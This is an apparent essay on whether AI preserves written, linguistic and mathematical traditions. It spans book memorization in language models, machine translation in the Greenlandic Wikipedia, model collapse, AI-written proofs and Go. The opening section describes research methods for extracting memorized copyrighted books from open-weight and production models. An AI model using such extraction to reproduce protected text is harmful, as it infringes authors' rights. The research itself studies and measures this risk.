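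A model too small to store all its training data can still store some of it in full. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes how courts have come close to contradicting each other on this point. Their findings about what is in the weights can both be true. In November 2025 a London judge accepted that an image generator could not contain all its training pictures, which took up 220 terabytes, while its weights took up only 3.44 gigabytes. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics, because the lyrics they produced were too long and complex to be a coincidence.

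The most detailed evidence about books comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Open-weight models are ones whose weights anybody can download, which lets researchers compute exact probabilities. Cooper and colleagues gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

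p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Such products are usually tiny. Even if the model gave each correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the whole passage would have a probability of about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires about 87 per cent per token on average. They repeated the test every ten characters to the end of the book, which took about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*.

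They did this for 200 books and 14 models. They drew half of the books at random from Books3, a pirated collection that several of the models had been trained on, and chose the others to include both popular and obscure titles. To make sure they were not counting lucky guesses, they also tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. They found nothing memorized from those books except copyright notices and well-known quotations.

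Most of the models had memorized very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the most, but still less than 2 per cent of the text of most books. The exceptions included *1984*, which it had memorized practically in full, and the first Harry Potter book, at about 96 per cent. It had also memorized 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 and 6 per cent for two models of similar size from other companies. No model had memorized as much as 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

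Even these figures overstate how well the weights would serve as an archive. The researchers had to supply 50 tokens of a book to get the next 50, so anyone recovering a book this way would already need half of it. With longer prompts of 800 tokens, the recoverable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12 per cent to nearly 80, but that means supplying a couple of pages to get back a few lines. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, the right continuation would turn up only about once in a thousand attempts, with nothing to distinguish it from the other 999.

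Harry Potter was an exception. Cooper and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B generate the whole 304-page book almost perfectly, starting from just "Mr. and Mrs. D". The weights are a full record of this book, because someone who had them and knew how it began could print it again if every copy vanished.

Requiring an exact match may be too strict a test of preservation. Medieval scribes made mistakes on nearly every page, and we still say that they preserved Virgil. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens. For one open-weight model tested on Wikipedia, this raised the share of passages that could be extracted from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent, still leaving out more than 97 per cent. Commercial models seem to show the same unevenness.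 *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering a few books almost whole, including from one of Anthropic's models, but 10 per cent or less in most attempts.

The books that models memorize best also tend to be the least likely to be lost. Harry Potter has more than a hundred million copies, and people quote and copy popular books like it all over the internet, so the same sentences appear many times in a model's training data. A village history from 1974 appears once, if at all. If a disaster destroyed all paper and scans, we might recover Harry Potter from the model's weights, but almost nothing of the books that only a few people owned.

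### An archive or a reader

Alsup compared Anthropic's models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer". He was answering a legal question about copying, but the measurements fit his comparison rather well. Someone who has read a thousand novels can quote a few famous lines, has forgotten the exact wording of nearly all the rest, and may still write better for having read them. An archive, by contrast, can supply the exact text of a page that nobody has looked at for a century, without any understanding of it.

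A tradition can survive even when its exact words are forgotten. In the 1930s Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia who performed epics thousands of lines long. Some singers insisted that they repeated a song word for word as they had learned it, but the recordings showed that the wording changed with each performance. The tradition still thrived because singers learned from their elders how to make such songs.

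A model might preserve the skill in a tradition of that kind without storing a single performance. Whether it could also take part in the tradition, as the singers did, depends on more than its memory. *Beloved*, however, depends on the particular words Morrison chose. A model that could write a fine novel in her manner would have kept something other writers learn from her, but lost the book. Most of what Anthropic scanned is like *Beloved*, including the monographs, whose value lies partly in exact figures and references. So the weights preserve much of the ability to use a written tradition but very few of its works.

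A defender of the scanning could say that it lets little-read books help more people. Silicon Prairies quotes Melanie Walsh, who teaches information science at the University of Washington, as saying that one could argue that obscure academic books "may make a bigger impact as part of a Claude model". A monograph with two hundred readers might, through Claude, help answer questions from people who would never have opened it. The extraction tests are not evidence against this argument, since they measure wording, and a model can learn a fact from a book without memorizing the sentence that stated it. But no one has shown how much any one obscure book contributes. And people who learned from the monograph through Claude usually wouldn't know it, much like the Mayfly generation that sang its predecessors' songs without knowing whose they were. They would be continuing someone's work, but could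 not go back to it to see what the model had left out or got wrong.

Weights can also disappear quickly. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Ahmed and colleagues noticed by the end of November that it was gone from Claude's model menu. A company can train a successor only if it still has the texts, and no one can recover most of the scans from a model, so the scans are more important to keep than the weights.

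The model's weights would matter more if the texts survived but nobody could read them, as happened with Egyptian hieroglyphs. A model trained on the language while people still wrote it would have helped Champollion more than another thousand inscriptions, even if it could not reproduce any of them.

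## A small language whose written record fills with machine text

A language model could have helped Champollion decipher hieroglyphs only if the people who wrote its training text knew Egyptian. Similarly, Greenlandic Wikipedia would be a poor source for a model of Greenlandic, because hardly anyone who wrote for it knew the language.

Greenlandic is Greenland's official language and has roughly 60,000 speakers. Jacob Judah investigated its Wikipedia in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). The edition had some 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took over as administrator around 2021. He concluded that perhaps one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed. The other contributors did not speak Greenlandic, and more and more of them were pasting in machine translations. One article gave the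 population of Canada as 41. Wehr deleted almost everything, but the bad text kept coming, and he eventually wanted the site closed.

On 12 September 2025 the Language Committee, which rules on opening and closing Wikipedia's language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. In the decision, reproduced in the forum post *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee wrote that no viable community had formed in two decades, that most articles were short or unintelligible, and that machine translators had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. People in Greenland also seemed to dislike the project. Any remaining content would go to the Incubator, where new language editions start out.

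The committee did not say how many of the articles were bad translations. Judah's magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

Greenlanders had never taken up the Greenlandic Wikipedia, so AI did not drive them away from it. People who speak the language had contributed almost nothing to the site, and its closure did not end any cultural practice. Children in Greenland still learn Greenlandic at home and at school, and newspapers and the government still publish in it.

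### How bad text becomes training text

A site with few readers can still do harm if companies train models on it. In Eurac Research's *Greenland*, the minority-rights researcher Mattia Zeba describes a "doom loop". Someone who knows no Greenlandic uses a translation program to produce a Wikipedia article and publishes it unchecked. A company then trains its next model on the article along with the rest of the web. That model reproduces some of the old mistakes, and the next person who uses it publishes them together with new ones. A few thousand bad articles would hardly matter in English, which has so much other text, but Wikipedia can be one of the main sources of Greenlandic text online.

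In *AI oversættelsespraksis*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Greenland, Lorentzen (2026) compared machine translations with professional ones. Greenlandic usually puts last what Danish puts first, but in a text about fisheries the program kept the Danish order. It also left the abbreviation TAC unchanged, while the human translator worked out that it meant "total allowable catch" and put that into Greenlandic. A translator at the public broadcaster told Lorentzen that such programs make few errors translating into Danish but are useless for translating into Greenlandic. The tools are therefore worst at the kind of translation an outsider needs to fill a Greenlandic encyclopedia.

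How far the errors build up depends mainly on how much of the text comes from machines. Suppose that human writers make no mistakes. A model repeats whatever share of faulty sentences it finds in its training text, and also spoils a tenth of the sentences it would otherwise have got right. If w is the share of faulty sentences in the whole body of text and m is the share of text that machines write, each round gives

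w(next) = m × [w + 0.1 × (1 − w)]

The share of faulty sentences rises and then levels off. It settles at about 1 per cent if machines write 10 per cent of the text, 9 per cent if they write half, and 47 per cent if they write 90 per cent. If speakers check the machine text first and catch nine errors out of ten, that last figure falls to about 1 per cent.

These figures show how the loop works, but they don't measure the actual state of Greenlandic. Tracing a real error from a web page into a later model would be hard because most companies keep their training data secret.

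A model can also blur the differences within a language. Seediq, an indigenous language of Taiwan, has four dialect communities but only one language label. *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog Diff, describes a workshop where the organizers asked the model Grok to consult the Seediq Wikipedia and translate a Chinese paragraph. Speakers could understand most of the result, but it mixed features of different dialects. This was one demonstration, and the organizers could not tell whether their prompt or the software caused the mixing.

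People can narrow a language without machines. Standard Greenlandic comes from the west coast. Eurac Research notes that speakers of the eastern and far northern varieties have to use it at school and in public life, although they may barely understand it when they start.

### Model collapse

Bad translations add things to a language that its speakers never said. Machine text can also cause a language to lose rare and varied content through model collapse, which occurs when models repeatedly train on the output of earlier models. This can happen even if each model fits its training data as well as possible. Shumailov and colleagues coined the term in 2023 and published the standard account, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in 2024.

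In the simplest example, we draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve. We then fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Next we throw the numbers away, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and fit again.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. No other point gives a smaller average, so the result tends to be slightly less than it would be if we measured from the true mean. For n numbers, the shortfall is one part in n:

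expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent each round. After 100 rounds, it is about 37 per cent of its original value (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The median run keeps only about 13 per cent of the variance. The average is higher because in a few runs the variance grows by luck. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance would stop the average from falling, but the median run would still lose nearly two-thirds of its variance. The centre of the curve also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the true mean. After 100 rounds, the centre's root-mean-square distance from its starting point is about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

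Words can disappear altogether. Suppose a word form has a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and we draw a sample of 10,000 words. Each word has a probability of 0.9999 of being something else, so the probability that the form is missing from the whole sample is

0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model that only counted the words in this sample would never produce the form again. If each new model learns from a same-sized sample of the previous model's output, the form has about an 84 per cent chance of being gone by the tenth round. A form ten times as common is almost certain to survive the first round, but has an 18 per cent chance of being gone by the tenth.

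Real language models do more than count. In Greenlandic, one long word can express what takes a sentence in English, so many words are rare, and speakers routinely understand words they have never encountered. A model that has learned the parts of these words may also be able to combine them. But it cannot work out a rare root that never occurs in its training text, such as the name for one kind of sea ice.

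Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, trained a successor on its output, and repeated this for several generations. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original human text, quality fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens if developers keep all the old data and add each model's output to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows without limit if new data replace the old, but stays bounded if the data accumulate. By round k, the newest batch is 1/k of the data, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/k². The total squared error is therefore at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, times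 that of the first round. Experiments with small language models and with models of images and molecules showed the same contrast.

Later results are more mixed. Kazdan and colleagues found in *Collapse or Thrive?* that quality declines slowly if the data accumulate but each model trains on only a fixed-size sample of them. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues showed for a kind of regression that even a small constant share of machine-made data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, and argued that the most alarming predictions assume practices developers don't follow, such as throwing away all the human data. English shows little sign of collapse so far. The organizers of the Seediq workshop complained in 2026 that models were writing English and Chinese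 fluently and improving fast.

The difficulty for a small language is having enough human text to keep. Oqaasileriffik, Greenland's language secretariat, has a collection of Danish texts paired with Greenlandic translations. One of its staff told Lorentzen that nobody had yet checked whether the translations matched the originals, and that the secretariat would do more of this work if it had the resources. Even a perfect collection would only keep a model from getting worse. A model trained for a century on the Greenlandic of 2020 could remain stable while teenagers in Nuuk came to talk quite differently, and it would need their writing to keep up with those changes.

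### Fewer people writing

Fewer people now write for the largest public sites. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026) reports that the 22 biggest Wikipedias had about 190,000 contributors a month in 2026, down 20.5 per cent from their peak in 2020. The number making one to four edits a month fell by 24 per cent, and the number making a hundred or more by 9 per cent. Edits across all Wikimedia projects still rose by about 5 per cent on the year, but in July 2026 the busiest 1 per cent of contributors made almost half of all edits to those 22 Wikipedias.

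Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, did the analysis himself with help from AI models. He found that the number of casual contributors follows the number of mobile readers by about a month, and that the number of core contributors follows it by about eight months. He says this does not show that losing readers causes the loss of contributors. AI can't explain the whole decline, which began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

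Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, provides better evidence of a causal effect. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to the other sites. By the end of 2025, Stack Overflow was receiving a few thousand questions a month, down from around 200,000 at its peak.

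A programmer who asks a chatbot may get a good answer sooner and be better off for it. But nobody else can read the answer later, and no other programmer has had to explain anything. The public record and the practice of teaching one another can therefore both shrink without leaving anyone worse off day to day.

Small Wikipedia editions have few editors. Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Gujarati Wikipedia, which had about 30,800 articles and 84 active editors in May 2026. A single bot created nearly all of Cebuano Wikipedia's more than six million articles. An edition's article count is therefore weak evidence that people are writing in the language.

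Checking machine text properly is slow. Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), by the founder of a group that pays people to translate for Wikipedia, reports that 119 articles took 1,068 hours, about nine hours each. Translators changed 27 per cent of the AI-generated text before publishing it, and about three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced. If someone filled an edition the size of Gujarati Wikipedia with unchecked articles, and each took nine hours to correct, its 84 editors would each need about 3,300 hours.

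### Tools that speakers control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, shows that AI can also help a language. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori sentences aloud, and within ten days some 2,500 people had recorded more than 300 hours. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recognition system that can transcribe its archive of older native speakers, so that learners can search and listen to it. It declined to give the recordings to outside companies and wrote a licence that treats the data as something Māori people look after and should benefit from.

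The system matters for continuity because people can learn from recordings that would otherwise go unused. But transcripts alone will not make anyone speak Māori, and Te Hiku could hardly have built the system without thousands of people who already cared enough about the language to record themselves reading it aloud.

Greenland also has its own translation program. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) reports that the newspaper Sermitsiaq commissioned it and kept all its human translators. An Air Greenland employee told Lorentzen that the airline uses it for short internal news items, and that every item needs some correction before it goes out. The program does less damage there than similar software did on Wikipedia because someone who reads Greenlandic sees the text first.

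AI can also reduce the need for outside experts. Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, has around 10,000 speakers, and young people increasingly use Tok Pisin instead. The Conversation's *AI sidelines minority languages* describes how community members used AI coding tools to build a documentation site, where more than 80 users have contributed over 12,000 translations and elders review the entries. One of the article's contributors leads the project, so its account is likely to be favourable. Nobody yet knows whether the site will lead more children to speak Hula.

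A community may also want to keep some things from AI systems. Diff's *WACANA Connecting Indigenous Knowledge, AI, and Wikimedia Movement* (2026) recounts a role-playing exercise in Jakarta in which a technology company offers to preserve a village's language in return for its stories and recordings. The participants, many from indigenous communities, asked who would control the material and what would happen if it included sacred knowledge. Some things that one community was happy to publish were sacred to another. If a tradition allows only initiated people to learn a song, a public recording would preserve the song but break that rule, which is part of the tradition.

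A language can have many speakers and still lack a written presence online. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that a Wikipedia edition in Nawat, an indigenous language of El Salvador with far fewer speakers than Greenlandic, left the Wikimedia Incubator in January 2026 after 16 years. It was dormant for much of that time, until a group organized and trained others to write for it.

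### When the speakers would do as well in another language

The Greenlandic Wikipedia was inaccurate and not very useful, and better software could fix both problems without helping the language survive. In 2080, AI systems could write flawless Greenlandic in all its dialects and maintain an accurate encyclopedia of a million articles, while no child in Greenland learns the language from a speaker and all of them grow up speaking only English. Greenland today is nearly the opposite, with a failed encyclopedia and children who speak the language.

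Real cases seldom show whether anything would be lost if those English-speaking children lived just as well, because people rarely give up a language on equal terms. Global Voices' *Four villages in Tibet have a lot to tell us about AI* (2024) argues that speakers of endangered languages typically cannot improve their situation because political institutions exclude them. In Greenland, teaching switches mainly to Danish in upper secondary school, which puts students with weaker Danish at a disadvantage. Such pressure is unjust even if languages have no value of their own, so to test whether they do, we have to imagine that everyone changes language freely.

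In *Another View of Endangered Languages* (1992), the phonetician Peter Ladefoged recalled asking a speaker of Dahalo, a dying language of Kenya, whether his teenage sons spoke it. The man smiled and said they spoke only Swahili. He was proud that they had been to school and knew things he did not, and Ladefoged saw no grounds for telling him he was wrong. Nancy Dorian, who had studied the decline of Scottish Gaelic, replied in 1993 that regret often comes later, when grandchildren find that nobody passed the language on to them. This gives the father a good reason to hesitate, but the grandchildren's regret is part of their welfare, so it cannot show that the loss would matter if they didn't mind it.

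Kenan Malik went further in *Let Them Die* (2000), arguing that the point of a language is to communicate and that one with very few speakers no longer does this well. The argument is weaker than it looks, because people can speak two languages. The father could have taught his sons Dahalo and still sent them to a Swahili-language school. Learning both takes effort, but many children manage it, and some who learned only one language would gladly have made the effort later if anyone had been left to teach them.

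A common argument for preserving a language is that it contains things that would be lost with it. The reference publisher EBSCO lists history that survives only in oral traditions, and words with no direct translation, such as the Portuguese *saudade*. But much of that history can survive if the elders record or translate their stories before the language dies, and the EBSCO entry itself explains *saudade* in English as a deep state of nostalgia and longing. Puns, metre and the sound of a well-known line are harder to carry over. This is a reason to keep languages as works of art, but our comparison assumes that the new language has jokes and poems just as good.

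The legal philosopher Denise Réaume argues that a language is a shared human accomplishment, and that its speakers value taking part in it for its own sake as well as for what they can do with it. This explains why a speaker may resent being offered compensation for switching to another language. The argument applies less clearly to people like the Dahalo speaker's sons, who may never have valued taking part.

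Many people would also say that the world is better with many languages than with one, which is a reason to value diversity rather than continuity. AI systems could invent ten thousand new languages and teach them to children in ten thousand towns. If diversity were all we wanted, this would more than make up for losing every language now spoken. Anyone who still minds the loss cares about the particular languages people have handed down, as the linguist in Osaka cared about Welsh.

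That is a reason to keep a language, but probably a modest one when its speakers freely prefer another. They may also carry on much of their culture without it. Most Irish people now speak English as their first language, yet Irish writers still use stories and ways of speaking that came from Irish. The Dahalo speaker's sons could learn his stories in Swahili and so continue part of his culture. It is hard to see why he should have to value the missing part above everything he was proud of.

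Accuracy matters more to continuity once a language has no speakers left. In the 1990s Jessie Little Doe Baird began to revive Wampanoag, a language of Massachusetts that had had no fluent speakers for over a century. She worked partly from a Bible printed in 1663 and from letters and deeds that Wampanoag people had written. If Greenlandic also lost its speakers and were revived in 2300 from an archive of mostly unchecked machine translations, the new speakers could joke, argue and write poems in it as well as in any other language. But they might use Danish word order and words that no Greenlander ever said, and they would have nobody to ask which pages to trust.

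## Mathematics when machines write the proofs

Readers can usually check a proof for themselves, but for most of the history of mathematics this meant following the argument, which required years of training by other mathematicians. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of proofs that hardly anyone had read, and one that computers have confirmed but nobody yet fully understands.

### The October manuscripts

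On 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a model that it has not released. On 21 September the company said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and more than 100 other open problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

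OpenAI also supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers had only the written argument. Some of the manuscripts were wrong, and OpenAI withdrew three a day after the release and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on.

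Mathematicians have read some of the other manuscripts but have not reached a verdict on the whole set. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. The writing is also uneven. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

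Some of the profession's anger is about how OpenAI publishes. More than 8,000 people signed a statement complaining that the company had announced its Navier–Stokes solution without taking time to write it up properly or cite earlier work. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind each result. OpenAI published estimates of the computing but neither the prompts nor the model's name. Other mathematicians are delighted. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

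### A proof too long to read

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a large number is correct to roughly the first half of its digits. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had claimed only that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Anyone who had spent the six weeks in between studying that manuscript had been working through a proof of a much weaker theorem.

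Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need nearly 24 years to finish. A computer can check the code much faster because Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, within a day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had run several such checkers and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

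The kernel can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about. This was easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis, because verifiers could compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement. It is harder for a result about newly defined objects, because a mistake in a definition can result in a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People still have to judge whether the definitions match what mathematicians mean.

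### Truth, understanding and training

Alpöge wrote that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations short enough for specialists to follow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but it considers paying only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

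The mathematicians Hadari and Koberda argue in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) that once Lean accepted the proof, mathematicians could give public grounds for believing the theorem. Somebody still had to work out why the argument succeeds, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead.

A milder precedent came in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and some mathematicians were unhappy with a proof that nobody could check by hand. But Appel and Haken had devised the strategy themselves and could explain it, whereas no one could yet explain the strategy behind much of the Riemann proof.

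Mathematicians can come to understand a result after a machine has proved it, perhaps with help from the same machine. Hadari and Koberda note that mathematicians already report chatbots explaining some papers better than the people who wrote them. It is less clear what happens to the community that trains people to find and judge results. A supervisor traditionally gives a doctoral student an open problem that looks hard but manageable. The student spends months on approaches that fail, learns why they fail, and ends up with a theorem and the ability to look for others. If a model can find the theorem in an afternoon, the student can still do the exercise, but it will no longer count as a discovery, and a university may stop paying for it.

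A community can decline this way even when plenty of mathematics remains to be done. William Thurston described a case in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In the 1970s he proved several striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years people were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they thought he would leave little to prove. Thurston thought interesting questions remained, and he partly blamed his own writing, which gave others little to build on. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put more effort into spreading his ways of thinking, and many more people joined in. Unlike Thurston's foliation theorems, OpenAI's release covered many subjects at once.

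### Hadari and Koberda's case for human mathematics

To say what the October release added, Hadari and Koberda start from a model by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described a mathematical practice as five things:

P = (L, S, R, Q, M)

Kitcher describes a mathematical practice by five components: its language (L), the statements it accepts (S), its accepted ways of reasoning (R), the questions people think important (Q), and views about rigour and the goals of the subject (M). Hadari and Koberda add a sixth, κ, for what the community is capable of thinking and computing. Kitcher sees progress as change in the whole practice, not just growth in S. On Hadari and Koberda's reading, the October release greatly enlarged S but visibly changed L, Q and M much less. They report that one critic asked where the release's conjectures were.

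They distinguish knowledge from three other parts of mathematical work. Understanding means grasping how a body of ideas fits together. Making sense means fitting whole theories into the rest of mathematics, which often changes the rest, as happened after Lobachevsky and Bolyai discovered a geometry in which Euclid's parallel postulate fails. Figuring out means producing the concepts needed to study a confused situation at all. Robert Langlands did this in a seventeen-page handwritten letter whose ideas mathematicians have worked on for decades.

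Failed attempts can also advance mathematics. Euler noticed that the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a polyhedron satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Such exceptions made mathematicians revise what they meant by a polyhedron, which led to new concepts. Hadari and Koberda therefore count failed attempts as part of a practice. Their view gives some support to Sutherland's request that OpenAI publish the thousands of problems its model did not solve. OpenAI has released statistics about its attempts, but a list of the failures would show mathematicians where the difficulties are.

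Hadari and Koberda consider an extreme future in which the frontier of mathematical research is permanently beyond human reach, even with AI help, and ask why anyone should keep human mathematics going. Of the several reasons they give, they think the best is a duty to later generations. They argue that human institutions ought to help people flourish, and that taking part in intellectual life is important to flourishing. People can take part only if somebody trains them, in something like an apprenticeship that every generation has to repeat deliberately. So people alive now should not destroy the conditions that future people will need.

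They also argue that preserving a tradition's artifacts is not the same as preserving the conditions in which it can develop. A library could keep every paper and every line of Lean while nobody learned to pose a good question. If the human traditions disappeared, they add, we could not assume that AI systems would later restore them. (They used ChatGPT in preparing the essay, so they are not asking for mathematics without machines.)

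But most of these reasons are about welfare. Flourishing, in their broadly Aristotelian sense, is a way for a person's life to go well. Two other reasons they give, that education develops independent judgement and that intellectual communities are a human good, also concern welfare. None of the three can favour Inheritance over Fresh Start once we stipulate that lives go equally well in both. The people of Fresh Start have mathematicians too, who train their students and argue about definitions. If the duty is to give future people an intellectual life, it is met in Fresh Start as soon as the colonists have built one.

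Hadari and Koberda also want communities to have frameworks in which people can discuss and criticize what they know. Such frameworks are mostly useful for living together well, and Fresh Start can have them too. Hadari and Koberda also worry about domination, drawing on Philip Pettit, who held that a person with a kindly master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. A society that depends entirely on systems it cannot question or replace may be in a similar position, even if the systems never let it down. Someone can think this bad without thinking that anyone's life goes worse, so the comparison doesn't rule it out as a reason. But it is a reason to prefer self-government to dependence, and a people who had invented their own mathematics could govern themselves just as well as people who had inherited ours.

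Their remaining remark, that stewardship also preserves the "continued development of historically distinctive mathematical practices", is closer to continuity. It is partly a point about research. They hope to set up isolated communities of AI systems, let each develop its own mathematics, and compare the results with the human tradition, and living human mathematicians would be useful for that. The remark would support final value only if we cared about this particular tradition as the linguist in Osaka cares about Welsh. Hadari and Koberda don't claim that we do, and they don't need to, because their other reasons are enough for the real world, where lives would probably go worse without the tradition.

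### What happened to Go

Go players have lived with superhuman machines for a decade. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even as the top human player he would face an opponent that could not be defeated.

Most Go professionals kept playing, and they improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. A strong program used 58 billion simulated game patterns to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap between the two meant a better human decision. The quality of decisions changed little for over six decades, then rose clearly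 after AlphaGo.

Shin and colleagues found that players also made more moves nobody had played before after AlphaGo, and that such moves were now associated with better decisions. *New Scientist* reported that 63 per cent of games featured novel strategies in 2015 and 88 per cent in 2018.

*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared roughly 750,000 moves by professional Go players from before and after strong programs became available to the public in 2017. Players made fewer and smaller mistakes afterwards. They improved most in the early part of the game, and younger players improved more than older ones.

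These studies measure human moves against a machine's standard, which is reasonable if the aim is to win, since the machine beats human players. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from understanding. Openings recur, so a player can memorize what the program recommends, whereas the middle of a game is nearly always new. The largest gains came early in the game, which suggests that memory explains a good part of the improvement. Some professionals complain that everybody's openings now look alike. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can try many new sequences within a narrow range of fashionable openings.

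Professional Go has become richer in ideas and higher in quality, but fewer people play the game, at least in Japan. Japan had around six million Go players in 2010, two and a half million in 2015 and fewer than two million in the early 2020s, according to the country's annual leisure survey. Most of that decline came before AlphaGo's victory, so AI cannot have started it, though AI has not reversed it either.

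Human players have also kept some ability to judge the machines. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by slowly encircling its stones in a pattern it failed to detect. Researchers had discovered this weakness by training another program to search for one. Pelrine could learn to exploit it unaided only because he was already a strong player.

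Go is weaker evidence about mathematics than it seems, because a tournament between people will have a human winner however well machines play, while a theorem proved by a machine is proved for everybody. Go is more like the mathematical olympiads for schoolchildren than like research, and few people expect the olympiads to end because computers can solve the problems.

### Who steers a tradition

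Go players still decide their own rules, run their own tournaments and choose which games to admire. In mathematics, it is already less certain that people choose the questions. Some of the problems in OpenAI's October release were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with these problems. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about this.

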